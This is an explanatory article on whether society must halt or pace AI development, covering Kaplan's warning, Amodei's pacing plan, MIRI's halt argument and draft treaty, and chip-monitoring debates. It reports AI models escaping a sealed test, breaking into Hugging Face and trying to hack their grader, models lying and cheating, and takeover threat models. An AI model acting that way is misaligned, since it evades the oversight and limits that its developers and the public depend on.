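# Is AI development at a point where society must decide whether to proceed?

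## What it means to say that society must decide whether to proceed with AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies train computer systems on very large amounts of text, code and other data. Each generation of these systems can do more of the work that people do, including building AI, and some of the companies' leaders say that humanity will soon have to choose whether to continue. Jared Kaplan, co-founder and chief scientist of the AI company Anthropic, told the Guardian in December 2025 that between 2027 and 2030 humanity must decide whether to let AI systems train their own successors, a step he called "the ultimate risk".

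That is a narrower question than whether to have AI at all. At present, human researchers decide what a new model should learn, run the experiments and check the results. Kaplan was asking whether to remove them from this process and let a system about as capable as its makers build a more capable one, which would then build another. He was fairly hopeful about keeping AI under control up to roughly the human level, and much less sure about controlling it beyond that. A society that answered "no" could keep using its existing models, and human researchers could keep improving them.

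The line is less clear than it sounds, though. A month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI already produced much of the company's code and that the loop of AI building AI "has already started". If laboratories hand over research one task at a time, Kaplan's single decision becomes hundreds of small ones, and somebody would have to say which of them counts as crossing the line.

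### Stakes, recognition and choice

Statements like Kaplan's contain three separate claims. The first is that what happens in this period will matter enormously and be hard to undo. The second is that people can recognize such a period while they are in it, and early enough to act. The third is that some company, government or group of them acting together is able to choose.

A society can go through a change with very high stakes without recognizing them or being able to choose whether the change happens. The beginnings of farming, some ten thousand years ago, are an example. Few changes have done more to shape later history. Farming fed larger populations, which could not have gone back to hunting and gathering without mass starvation. But the change took many generations. A family that sowed wild wheat could not have known what it was starting, and no chief or council could have stopped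 everyone else from farming.

Farming was therefore a *turning point*, a period whose events change the later course of history whether or not anyone chose them. A *decision point* is a turning point at which identifiable actors can still choose whether to proceed, and after which they have less freedom to choose. It is easy to mistake an argument that AI has reached a turning point for an argument that it has reached a decision point.

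People who work on the technology already have trouble recognizing when the moment has come. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, recalls hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away. On 25 July 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", the supposed point at which self-improving machines make change too fast for people to follow. Riemer and Peter, writing for the University of Sydney, argue that he is wrong. Kaplan's window opens in 2027. These people were judging very different systems, and the later judgments deserve more weight than the one from 2023, but they still disagree about whether the moment is ahead or has already arrived.

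Making the choice is harder still. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) describes the companies as having to either slow down and risk falling behind or press ahead and risk losing control. A company that recognizes the need for a decision may still conclude that stopping alone would only give a rival the lead. "Humanity", the subject of Kaplan's sentence, has no institution that could make the decision.

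### The main terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. *Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. The distinction matters because Kaplan is optimistic only up to about the level of AGI. Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", which falls somewhere between the two. He means a model smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields that can run as millions of copies, each working ten to a hundred times faster than a person.

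AI might move quickly from one level to the other through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, explains the idea by starting with ordinary chatbots, which answer questions. A more capable model completes a long task by itself. Eventually the task could be training the next model, with no human involved.

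*Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or society intend, including in situations its training did not cover. Self-improvement makes alignment failures more serious, because a flaw in one generation could pass into the next while people understood less and less of the process. *Frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, would face this problem first. They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

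*Lock-in* is a state of affairs that stays very hard to reverse for a long time. Human extinction is the extreme case. Another example would be a government that used AI to make itself impossible to remove.

A *halt* stops the training of more capable AI, either permanently or until developers meet stated conditions. *Pacing* limits how fast capabilities advance without stopping development. "Pause" usually means a temporary halt, but people also use it to mean pacing.

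### Earlier versions of the idea

In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, described the mechanism that worries Kaplan. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* ends the passage, as people often do, with his remark that this machine would be the last invention humans need ever make. The longer quotation on Bookmate, an e-book site, includes his proviso that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to control it.

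Good did not think this was a reason to hesitate. He wrote that human survival depended on building the machine early. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that tracks predictions about superintelligence, lists that forecast as wrong. The error is little evidence against the mechanism he described, but it is a reason to be cautious about predicted dates.

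The astronomer Carl Sagan offered a different picture, of a young species that has acquired dangerous powers before it is mature enough to handle them. Amodei took the title of his essay from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which the heroine wants to ask an alien civilisation how it survived its "technological adolescence". Sagan was thinking mostly of nuclear weapons. In a commentary recorded for the tenth anniversary of his television series *Cosmos* and transcribed as *Our Technological Adolescence*, he imagined a God telling humanity that it was up to them whether they used their technology to destroy themselves or to reach the stars.

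Taken seriously, the metaphor of adolescence leaves no option of declining to proceed. An adolescent cannot choose whether to grow up, and Amodei calls the coming passage "inevitable". Sagan's choice is about how to use rockets, reactors and computers that already exist.

In March 2023, the signatories of an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. The pause was meant for developing shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. *Trump's AI Deregulation Is His Oppenheimer Moment* (Klare, 2025) reports that more than 1,000 people signed the letter, which warned of "profound risks to society and humanity".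 The signatories also wrote that decisions of this size "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". They had no power to enforce the pause, and no leading laboratory stopped.

### The alarm of September 2026

The next large wave of alarm began in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed environment during a cybersecurity test, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic reported at about the same time that its own models had also escaped. That month more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it, and Pachocki then published an essay about self-improving AI.

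In early September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that went much further. According to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026), the bill would ban the development of superintelligence, temporarily pause advanced AI, and direct the US government to seek international agreements with the same aims.

On Tuesday 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he had spent three years in research at Anthropic and OpenAI and thought both cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". By Thursday the post had 159 million views, according to Newton. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science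 at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

Politicians reacted within days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and in Britain a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. Fortune (2026) reported that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wanted "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that by the end of the month, world leaders had discussed AI at the UN General Assembly and during Xi Jinping's visit to the White House.

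Coxon's message was not new, so the reaction to it does not by itself show that the moment to decide had come. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that Jan Leike said much the same on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, to 6.1 million views, and that Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 reached about a million. Lichtenberg thinks the audience had changed, partly because the public had turned against data centres over the preceding months. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that the year's incidents and breakthroughs had made people more receptive than they were to earlier warnings. Lichtenberg also cites the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief coming to seem more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true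 warning as well as a false one, so 159 million views are almost no evidence of who is right.

Critics argued instead that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that suits them. That explanation fits Coxon poorly, because he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity would have vested. His sincerity does not make him correct, and Axios conceded that warnings this vague are impossible to check. The week did show that people still working on the problem would express the fear publicly under their own names, and that a legislator could propose stopping without being ridiculed.

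### The phrase "Oppenheimer moment"

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos that built the first atomic bombs, and later argued for international control of nuclear weapons. His name became common in the AI debate in July 2023, when Christopher Nolan's film about him came out. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by The Odyssey director Chris Nolan* quotes Nolan as saying that leading AI researchers "literally refer to this — right now — as their Oppenheimer moment". He meant that they were looking to history to learn what scientists owe the world when they invent something dangerous.

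Others have used the phrase "Oppenheimer moment" to mean different things. Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, used it that same month in the title of his New York Times essay, *Our Oppenheimer Moment*. He concluded that nobody should halt development, according to Meyer's (2023) summary in *Palantir's Alex Karp promotes the A.I. military-industrial complex*. Klare, a scholar of peace and security, uses the phrase to accuse senior officials of unleashing a potentially cataclysmic technology without knowing the consequences or having rigorous safeguards. His example is President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, was talking about autonomous weapons when he told a 2024 conference that this was "the Oppenheimer moment of our generation", according to the Arms Control Association's *Strong Support at Conference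 for 'Killer Robot' Regulation*. He wanted states to regulate such weapons while prevention was still possible.

Torenberg (2026) argues in *AI’s Oppenheimer Moment*, published by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, that the chance to refuse has already passed. He imagines a private company that owns the atomic bomb in 1945 and sets conditions on President Truman's use of it, and concludes that the only choice left is whom to trust with such a weapon. Gardels, in *An ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ For The Progenitors Of AI*, worries about the danger to scientists in "the other Oppenheimer moment", when a government punishes an inventor for urging cooperation with its rivals.

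The phrase reliably conveys that the stakes are high, but very little else. Nolan applies it to scientists, Klare to officials, and Torenberg to whoever ends up holding the weapon. Karp and Klare draw opposite lessons from it.

### The four main views

Four answers to the question dominate the debate. Some people, including Sanders and Casar, want to stop before anyone builds superintelligence. Others, including many who signed the July 2026 letter, would continue at a controlled pace. A third camp, close to Karp and the Trump administration's Action Plan, would continue without delay, because it expects great benefits or fears that a rival will get there first. A fourth group denies that there is a single moment of decision. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and his co-authors, whom Gardels quotes, see "multiple natural checkpoints" at which researchers can deal with problems as they appear.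 Much of the disagreement concerns questions of fact and judgment on which evidence exists. People differ over what the history of nuclear weapons shows, whether anyone can recognise a decisive moment in advance, and how close AI is to a point after which society can no longer choose. They also differ over whether societies have ever held back a technology they could have built, what a delay would be worth, and who would have the standing and the power to decide.

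## The case for stopping before superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known argument for a halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment for about twenty years, and Soares is its president. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with techniques like the current ones, and with no better understanding of AI than people have now, it will kill everyone. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) gives their central reason, which is that the people who build such a system lose control of it by default. A much better science of AI could in principle change that.

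### From unsolved alignment to a halt

The argument starts from how developers make AI models. They run an automated process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, until the model does well at its tasks, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can edit a goal into those numbers by hand or say with certainty how the model will act in a new situation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe the resulting problems in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*: users can still trick models into producing forbidden material, and models cheat on tasks and lie to users even though developers try to prevent it.

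People inside the leading companies now concede that alignment is unsolved. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that Hubinger said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and that Pachocki wrote in the same week that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

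Engineers usually solve problems by building something, watching it fail and trying again, so an unsolved problem alone is not a reason to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares think this method will not work for superintelligence. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, they divide the future at the point where AI becomes able to kill everyone if it prefers to. Developers can run as many tests as they like before that point, but the alignment has to hold afterward, when the AI is able to kill everyone.

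One argument for stopping is that testing an AI while it is too weak to take over reveals little about what it would do once it could. Suppose someone is thinking of making a co-worker called Bob dictator of a country, and tests him first as mock dictator of a town. Bob might behave perfectly there, knowing that the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the job, so the test would show little about what he would do with an army. Tricking a weaker AI into thinking it could take over has the same flaw, because an AI that falls for the trick is a different system from one that sees a real opportunity.

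In a 2026 essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky compares the problem to launching space probes. Controllers lost contact with the $813 million Mars Observer after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve during the flight, built up in the feed lines, and exploded when the engine restarted. Nobody could fix the valve, though people could at least build another probe.

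Scher and colleagues say that no one can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it, so developers can't rely on stopping just short of a dangerous level of capability. They also think a late stop would be harder to enforce than an early one. Governments only have to control training while existing models are harmless to run, but once a model could cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research, they have to control its use as well.

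Yudkowsky and Soares want AI development to stop now because, they argue, the last safe time to stop is before anyone builds a dangerous system, and nobody knows how close that is. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, they say that preventing superintelligence therefore "essentially amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely", and they expect the stop to last for decades.

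### Which premises carry the conclusion

Even if developers get only one attempt, it does not follow that they will fail. A country can also lose a war only once, but as a reader noted in the discussion of *Irretrievability*, one of the two sides often succeeds. A single attempt is hopeless only if people know too little when they make it. This argument for stopping therefore depends on how much of what researchers learn from weaker systems also applies to stronger ones.

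Several alignment researchers think people can learn a good deal about alignment from mistakes. Paul Christiano expects them to learn a lot from experiments and trial and error. Anthropic's Samuel Marks notes that AI systems may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers some chances to catch and study them. The break-in at Hugging Face is a fairly good example of this. OpenAI's models did something seriously wrong, people found out, and the company paused parts of its frontier development.

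Yudkowsky's defenders reply that experiments do teach something, but they doubt that experiments teach enough. Neither side can measure whether they do, because a series of failures that people caught and corrected would look the same whether or not the lessons would hold for superintelligence.

The case for a halt does not depend on the book's near-certainty, which is easier to attack than a lower estimate. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* calls an AI takeover plausible and rejects only the claim that it is more than 98% likely. Scher and colleagues argue from a 10% chance of extinction, a risk they say no one would accept in the nuclear industry. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

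The lower figure makes the argument harder to make, though. If building superintelligence is almost sure to kill everyone, a halt is better than nearly any alternative. At 10%, supporters have to show that a halt would reduce the risk more than slower, more careful development would, and that its own dangers are smaller than the danger it removes.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

People can want a halt without accepting the book's odds. On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, published its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and strong public support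 for going ahead.

The prohibition would not cover existing chatbots or specialised medical systems, which fall well short of superintelligence. But the sentence does not define what counts as developing superintelligence, so a company training a model somewhat better than its last one could deny that its work counted.

Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists the first signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Prince Harry and Meghan also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter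 65* counted five Nobel laureates and more than 50,000 signatures in all. The total later passed 71,000.

These people don't all want the same thing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, calls autonomous smarter-than-human machines immoral and "completely unnecessary". Good evidence of safety would satisfy Russell but seems unlikely to satisfy Moore.

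Yudkowsky and Soares use a story to illustrate a problem with the condition about scientific consensus. Aliens offer Earth great wealth for making an interstellar delivery, but will destroy the planet if the delivery fails. Physicists have just discovered Newton's laws, which predict almost everything they can observe, and they ask for permission to launch. The only warnings are a few small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit. The launch would fail because Newton's laws break down near the speed of light, but most physicists might well have voted for it. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a realistic regulator would know to refuse, which is part of why they think humanity should "back off from the problem entirely".

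### A draft treaty

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues of MIRI's technical governance team published a draft of a possible prohibition under international law. The United States and China would lead a coalition that tried to bring in every other country. Scher and colleagues think a partial halt would not last. They estimate that if the US stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China both stopped but did not enforce a halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

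The draft limits training by the amount of computation, which it counts in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that a chip performs:

| Size of training run | Rule in the draft |
|--|--|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run, which may use only methods on an approved list |
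| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles |

A lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models. The limits are tight. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times what the draft would allow. The authors would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can know that before training, so they limit computation instead.

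Governments would also have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared facility within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals own that many. Inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use would help show whether the owners were running old models, which the draft permits, or training new ones. The 16-chip limit is meant to match the training limits. At half their theoretical speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could reach the lower training threshold but would find the upper one impractical.

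The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, research into spreading a training run across many small sites, and the design of better AI chips. Some of this work could continue under monitoring, but doing, publishing or teaching the rest would break the treaty. Scientists could still develop AI for particular purposes, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs. To check compliance, governments could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors inside some organisations.

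Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they say could take decades. The conditions for lifting it might include many years of success at solving alignment problems, agreement that alignment methods work for superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. They suggest that development then resume in a globally monitored project. The US and China could each veto a change to the training limits, so in principle either could prolong the halt against the other's wishes. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this plan does not exist, and they describe a staged version that begins with transparency measures.

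### Hendrycks's call, and how long a halt would last

At the New York Times' DealBook Summit on 18 November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. The moderator said Hendrycks had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until a few hours earlier. *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he used to favour narrow technical rules. He said the companies had blocked those for years and "a more blunt intervention" was now necessary. His pause would exempt narrow systems such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models while making them more reliable and secure and helping to patch critical infrastructure.

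An "indefinite" ban has no set end date, but it need not be permanent. A *permanent ban* would rule out superintelligence whatever researchers later discovered, and Moore's objections seem to call for one. A *conditional ban* ends when stated conditions hold, however long that takes. The Statement and the draft treaty both propose this kind. A *timed pause* ends on a set date, like the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter. Hendrycks's proposal has no end date, so it is more like a conditional ban than a timed pause.

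The argument that people get only one attempt gives little support to a timed pause. If alignment is still unsolved when the pause ends, the companies will resume work facing the same danger. Scher and colleagues accept that a halt of, say, five years might reduce the risk substantially, but are not confident it would be enough. One reply is that AI could do the alignment research itself, and much faster. Anthropic's alignment team is working toward this. Scher and colleagues call relying on AI for this "an irresponsible gamble", because early systems might be unable to solve the problem or might not be aligned themselves.

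A conditional ban has a weakness of its own, because nobody has defined a "broad scientific consensus" or chosen who would declare that one exists. In practice, the ban could last forever or end as soon as governments lost patience.

### Whether a ban would need a surveillance state

Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink and now runs Science Corporation, said on the same panel as Hendrycks that enforcing a ban on AI training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". This is a serious worry because AI chips are general-purpose, so inspectors can't tell whether someone is misusing them without learning something about what the chips are computing. Governments can control the supply of uranium, by contrast, without watching the people who use electricity from nuclear plants.

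Supporters of a halt reply that only large concentrations of specialised chips need monitoring. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 chips, each using about as much power as an American home. Satellites can find data centres of that size. Chip production also depends on a few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a key machine used to produce them.

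The blogger Scott Alexander, in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), compares chip controls to the American rules for addictive medicines. Factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections, which greatly aggravates doctors and patients but has not created a "global panopticon". Alexander is defending a US–Chinese plan for pacing AI, but its chip controls resemble those in the draft treaty. He adds that the largest successful training run on scattered chips reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world.

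The reply is convincing for the training methods of 2025, but those methods are improving. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. If that continued, in about eight years it would take 16 chips to train a model that takes 100,000 of the same chips today, and nobody would be monitoring a cluster that small. The share of the world's phones and computers in Alexander's example would fall to around 0.1% in four years. These figures extend an average trend, and progress might slow down or jump. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

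This is why the draft treaty restricts research. The restriction weakens the claim that only chips need watching, because governments would have to monitor people too. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. Monitoring the careers of tens of thousands of scientists, and punishing those who did forbidden research, would be far less extensive than Hodak's exhaustive surveillance but would go well beyond inspecting data centres. Alexander's comparison with medicines does not cover such monitoring, because the plan he defends would require companies to publish their training research. If the research ban failed, Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous. They are unsure whether anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be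 wrong to try.

Existing models may also need closer monitoring than Scher and colleagues assumed. In August 2025 they judged that running these models could do little to bring superintelligence nearer, so inspectors only had to make sure that nobody was training new ones. Curi and colleagues report that in September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". If such a system can discover better training methods, inspectors also need to know what people are using it for. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controls on the use of models would be more invasive.

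They also reply to Hodak that having no treaty would threaten freedom more, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling an aligned superintelligence, with very little to stop them from taking power permanently. This argument will mainly persuade people who think alignment might succeed, since the authors themselves expect that nobody would control the first superintelligence. The treaty would also concentrate power. It allows verification through hardware that would let the US and Chinese governments, acting together, disable AI chips remotely.

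## The case for continuing at a controlled pace

Many people who want to pace AI development accept much of the argument for a halt. They agree that nobody has solved alignment and that AI systems building their own successors could escape human control. They disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about how much careful developers can reduce the risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls that people used to ask him whether AI was worth the risk, as though the chance of disaster were fixed. He thought it depended on how carefully people trained a model, how well they could see what was happening inside it, and whether they would hold it back if something looked wrong. "With the right choices", he writes, people can make the risks "very small".

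In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that Anthropic's standards are anywhere near high enough for the systems that come next.

### Why Amodei wants to slow down

In January 2026 Amodei called the transition to powerful AI inevitable. By June his main worry was that governments were too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) warned that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country of geniuses in the several years Congress can take to pass a law. At about the same time, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing development, loosely modelled on treaties limiting intermediate-range missiles. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon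 start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who did not think the proposal was genuine and suspected that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

In September Amodei argued that companies had to improve their models more slowly. One of the two reasons he gives for changing his mind in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it had become better at building the next generation of AI. Unchecked, this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

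His other reason is the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei thinks that was because the agents' abilities were still limited. He worries that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wants every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to it.

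He proposes a plan with three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives *embedded evaluators*, people from an outside organisation, the kind of access an employee has. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
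3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for its competitors. The other two steps depend on it, because a promise to slow down is worth little if no outsider can check it. Amodei points to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks.

Companies could keep training new models under the plan, and the word "pacing" doesn't specify how fast. Mowshowitz reports in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that Dean W. Ball, who signed the July letter, says he and most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". A person could therefore support pacing and still expect AI to advance faster next year than this year.

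### Why not in 2023?

When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, Amodei thought the idea made little sense because he did not see what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or do much deception or hacking. Trying to solve alignment by studying them, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study. If a controlled pace gained "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities, and developers spent the time on alignment, he believes they could greatly reduce the risk.

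This is a reasonable explanation of why alignment researchers might have wasted a pause in 2023, but it works less well for governments. The letter's signatories wanted shared safety rules and outside auditors. Amodei now wants Congress to require something close to that, and he has complained about how long Congress takes. He partly answers this objection in his June essay, where he wrote that nobody in those years knew what form AI's effects would take, so good policies would have been hard to design even if politicians had wanted them.

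Critics could also use his comparison with bacteria against him. If the models of 2023 were too different from today's to show anyone how to align today's models, then today's models may be too different from a superintelligence to show anyone how to align one. Amodei's argument requires that lessons from today's models apply to later ones, but Yudkowsky and Soares think those lessons will stop applying when they matter most.

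### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November 2026, is an early outline of a US law with five principles. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes most of them at length. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The fifth principle, "pacing the frontier", would involve blocking models that reached certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over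 safety concerns*).

The fourth principle, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (RSI), is the most novel. Amodei points out that self-improvement is a matter of degree. Companies have used AI for years to write code for filtering data and to make calculations on their chips more efficient. At the far end is what he calls "full RSI", self-improvement without any human intervention or understanding, which he thinks would be dangerous for any company to attempt. AI cannot do this yet, but he says it may be able to in the near future. The law therefore needs to set a limit between these two levels.

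Amodei proposes a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use that model to improve the capabilities of later frontier models. An agency could make the period much longer. Under a 60-day rule, a company that finished a model on 1 March would have to keep using older models for capabilities research until the end of April, while the company and its evaluators studied the new one. Amodei compares the rule to the control rods that keep the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away.

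A 60-day waiting period would slow AI development less than it sounds, because research would continue during the wait with a model that is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the rule would delay ASI by about four months, well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for. Their estimate depends on one forecasting model, and an agency could extend the wait. Someone would also have to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable than the last, and a company that improved its models in many small steps might never trigger the rule.

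Amodei wants the federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states could exceed in most areas, and he does not want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. This is somewhat at odds with Anthropic's earlier lobbying. A leaked draft bill from the company would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, was not sure it was better than passing no bill.

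### Why he rejects a halt

Amodei also writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds, "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

The concern about authoritarian states is a strong objection to an American halt that China does not join. It is a weaker objection to the MIRI treaty, which would bind both countries, unless such a treaty is impossible to negotiate or enforce. The benefits are a strong reason to oppose a permanent ban, but a weaker reason to oppose a conditional one, which would postpone them. His belief that safe AI is possible matters most, because if he is wrong, the other two reasons become much weaker. Neither the US nor China would gain from a system that nobody could control.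 He does not specify there what evidence would make him stop.

Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports most of the proposed legislation but would pause AI research as soon as possible. The US would use the pause to show China it was serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowing down. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so China would catch up before a US-only slowdown had made the risk very small.

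The main disagreement is therefore about how much time alignment needs. Amodei's plan is attractive if a year or two of hard work on current models would be enough. If the work needs ten years, his third step, coordination with China, becomes the most important part of the plan rather than a hopeful extra.

### What Anthropic has done on its own

Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the framework voluntarily:

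| What Amodei proposes for every frontier developer | What Anthropic had done by early December 2026 |
|--|--|
| Embedded evaluators with employee-like access | Gave that access to staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors | Promised to wait 14 days, as an experiment |
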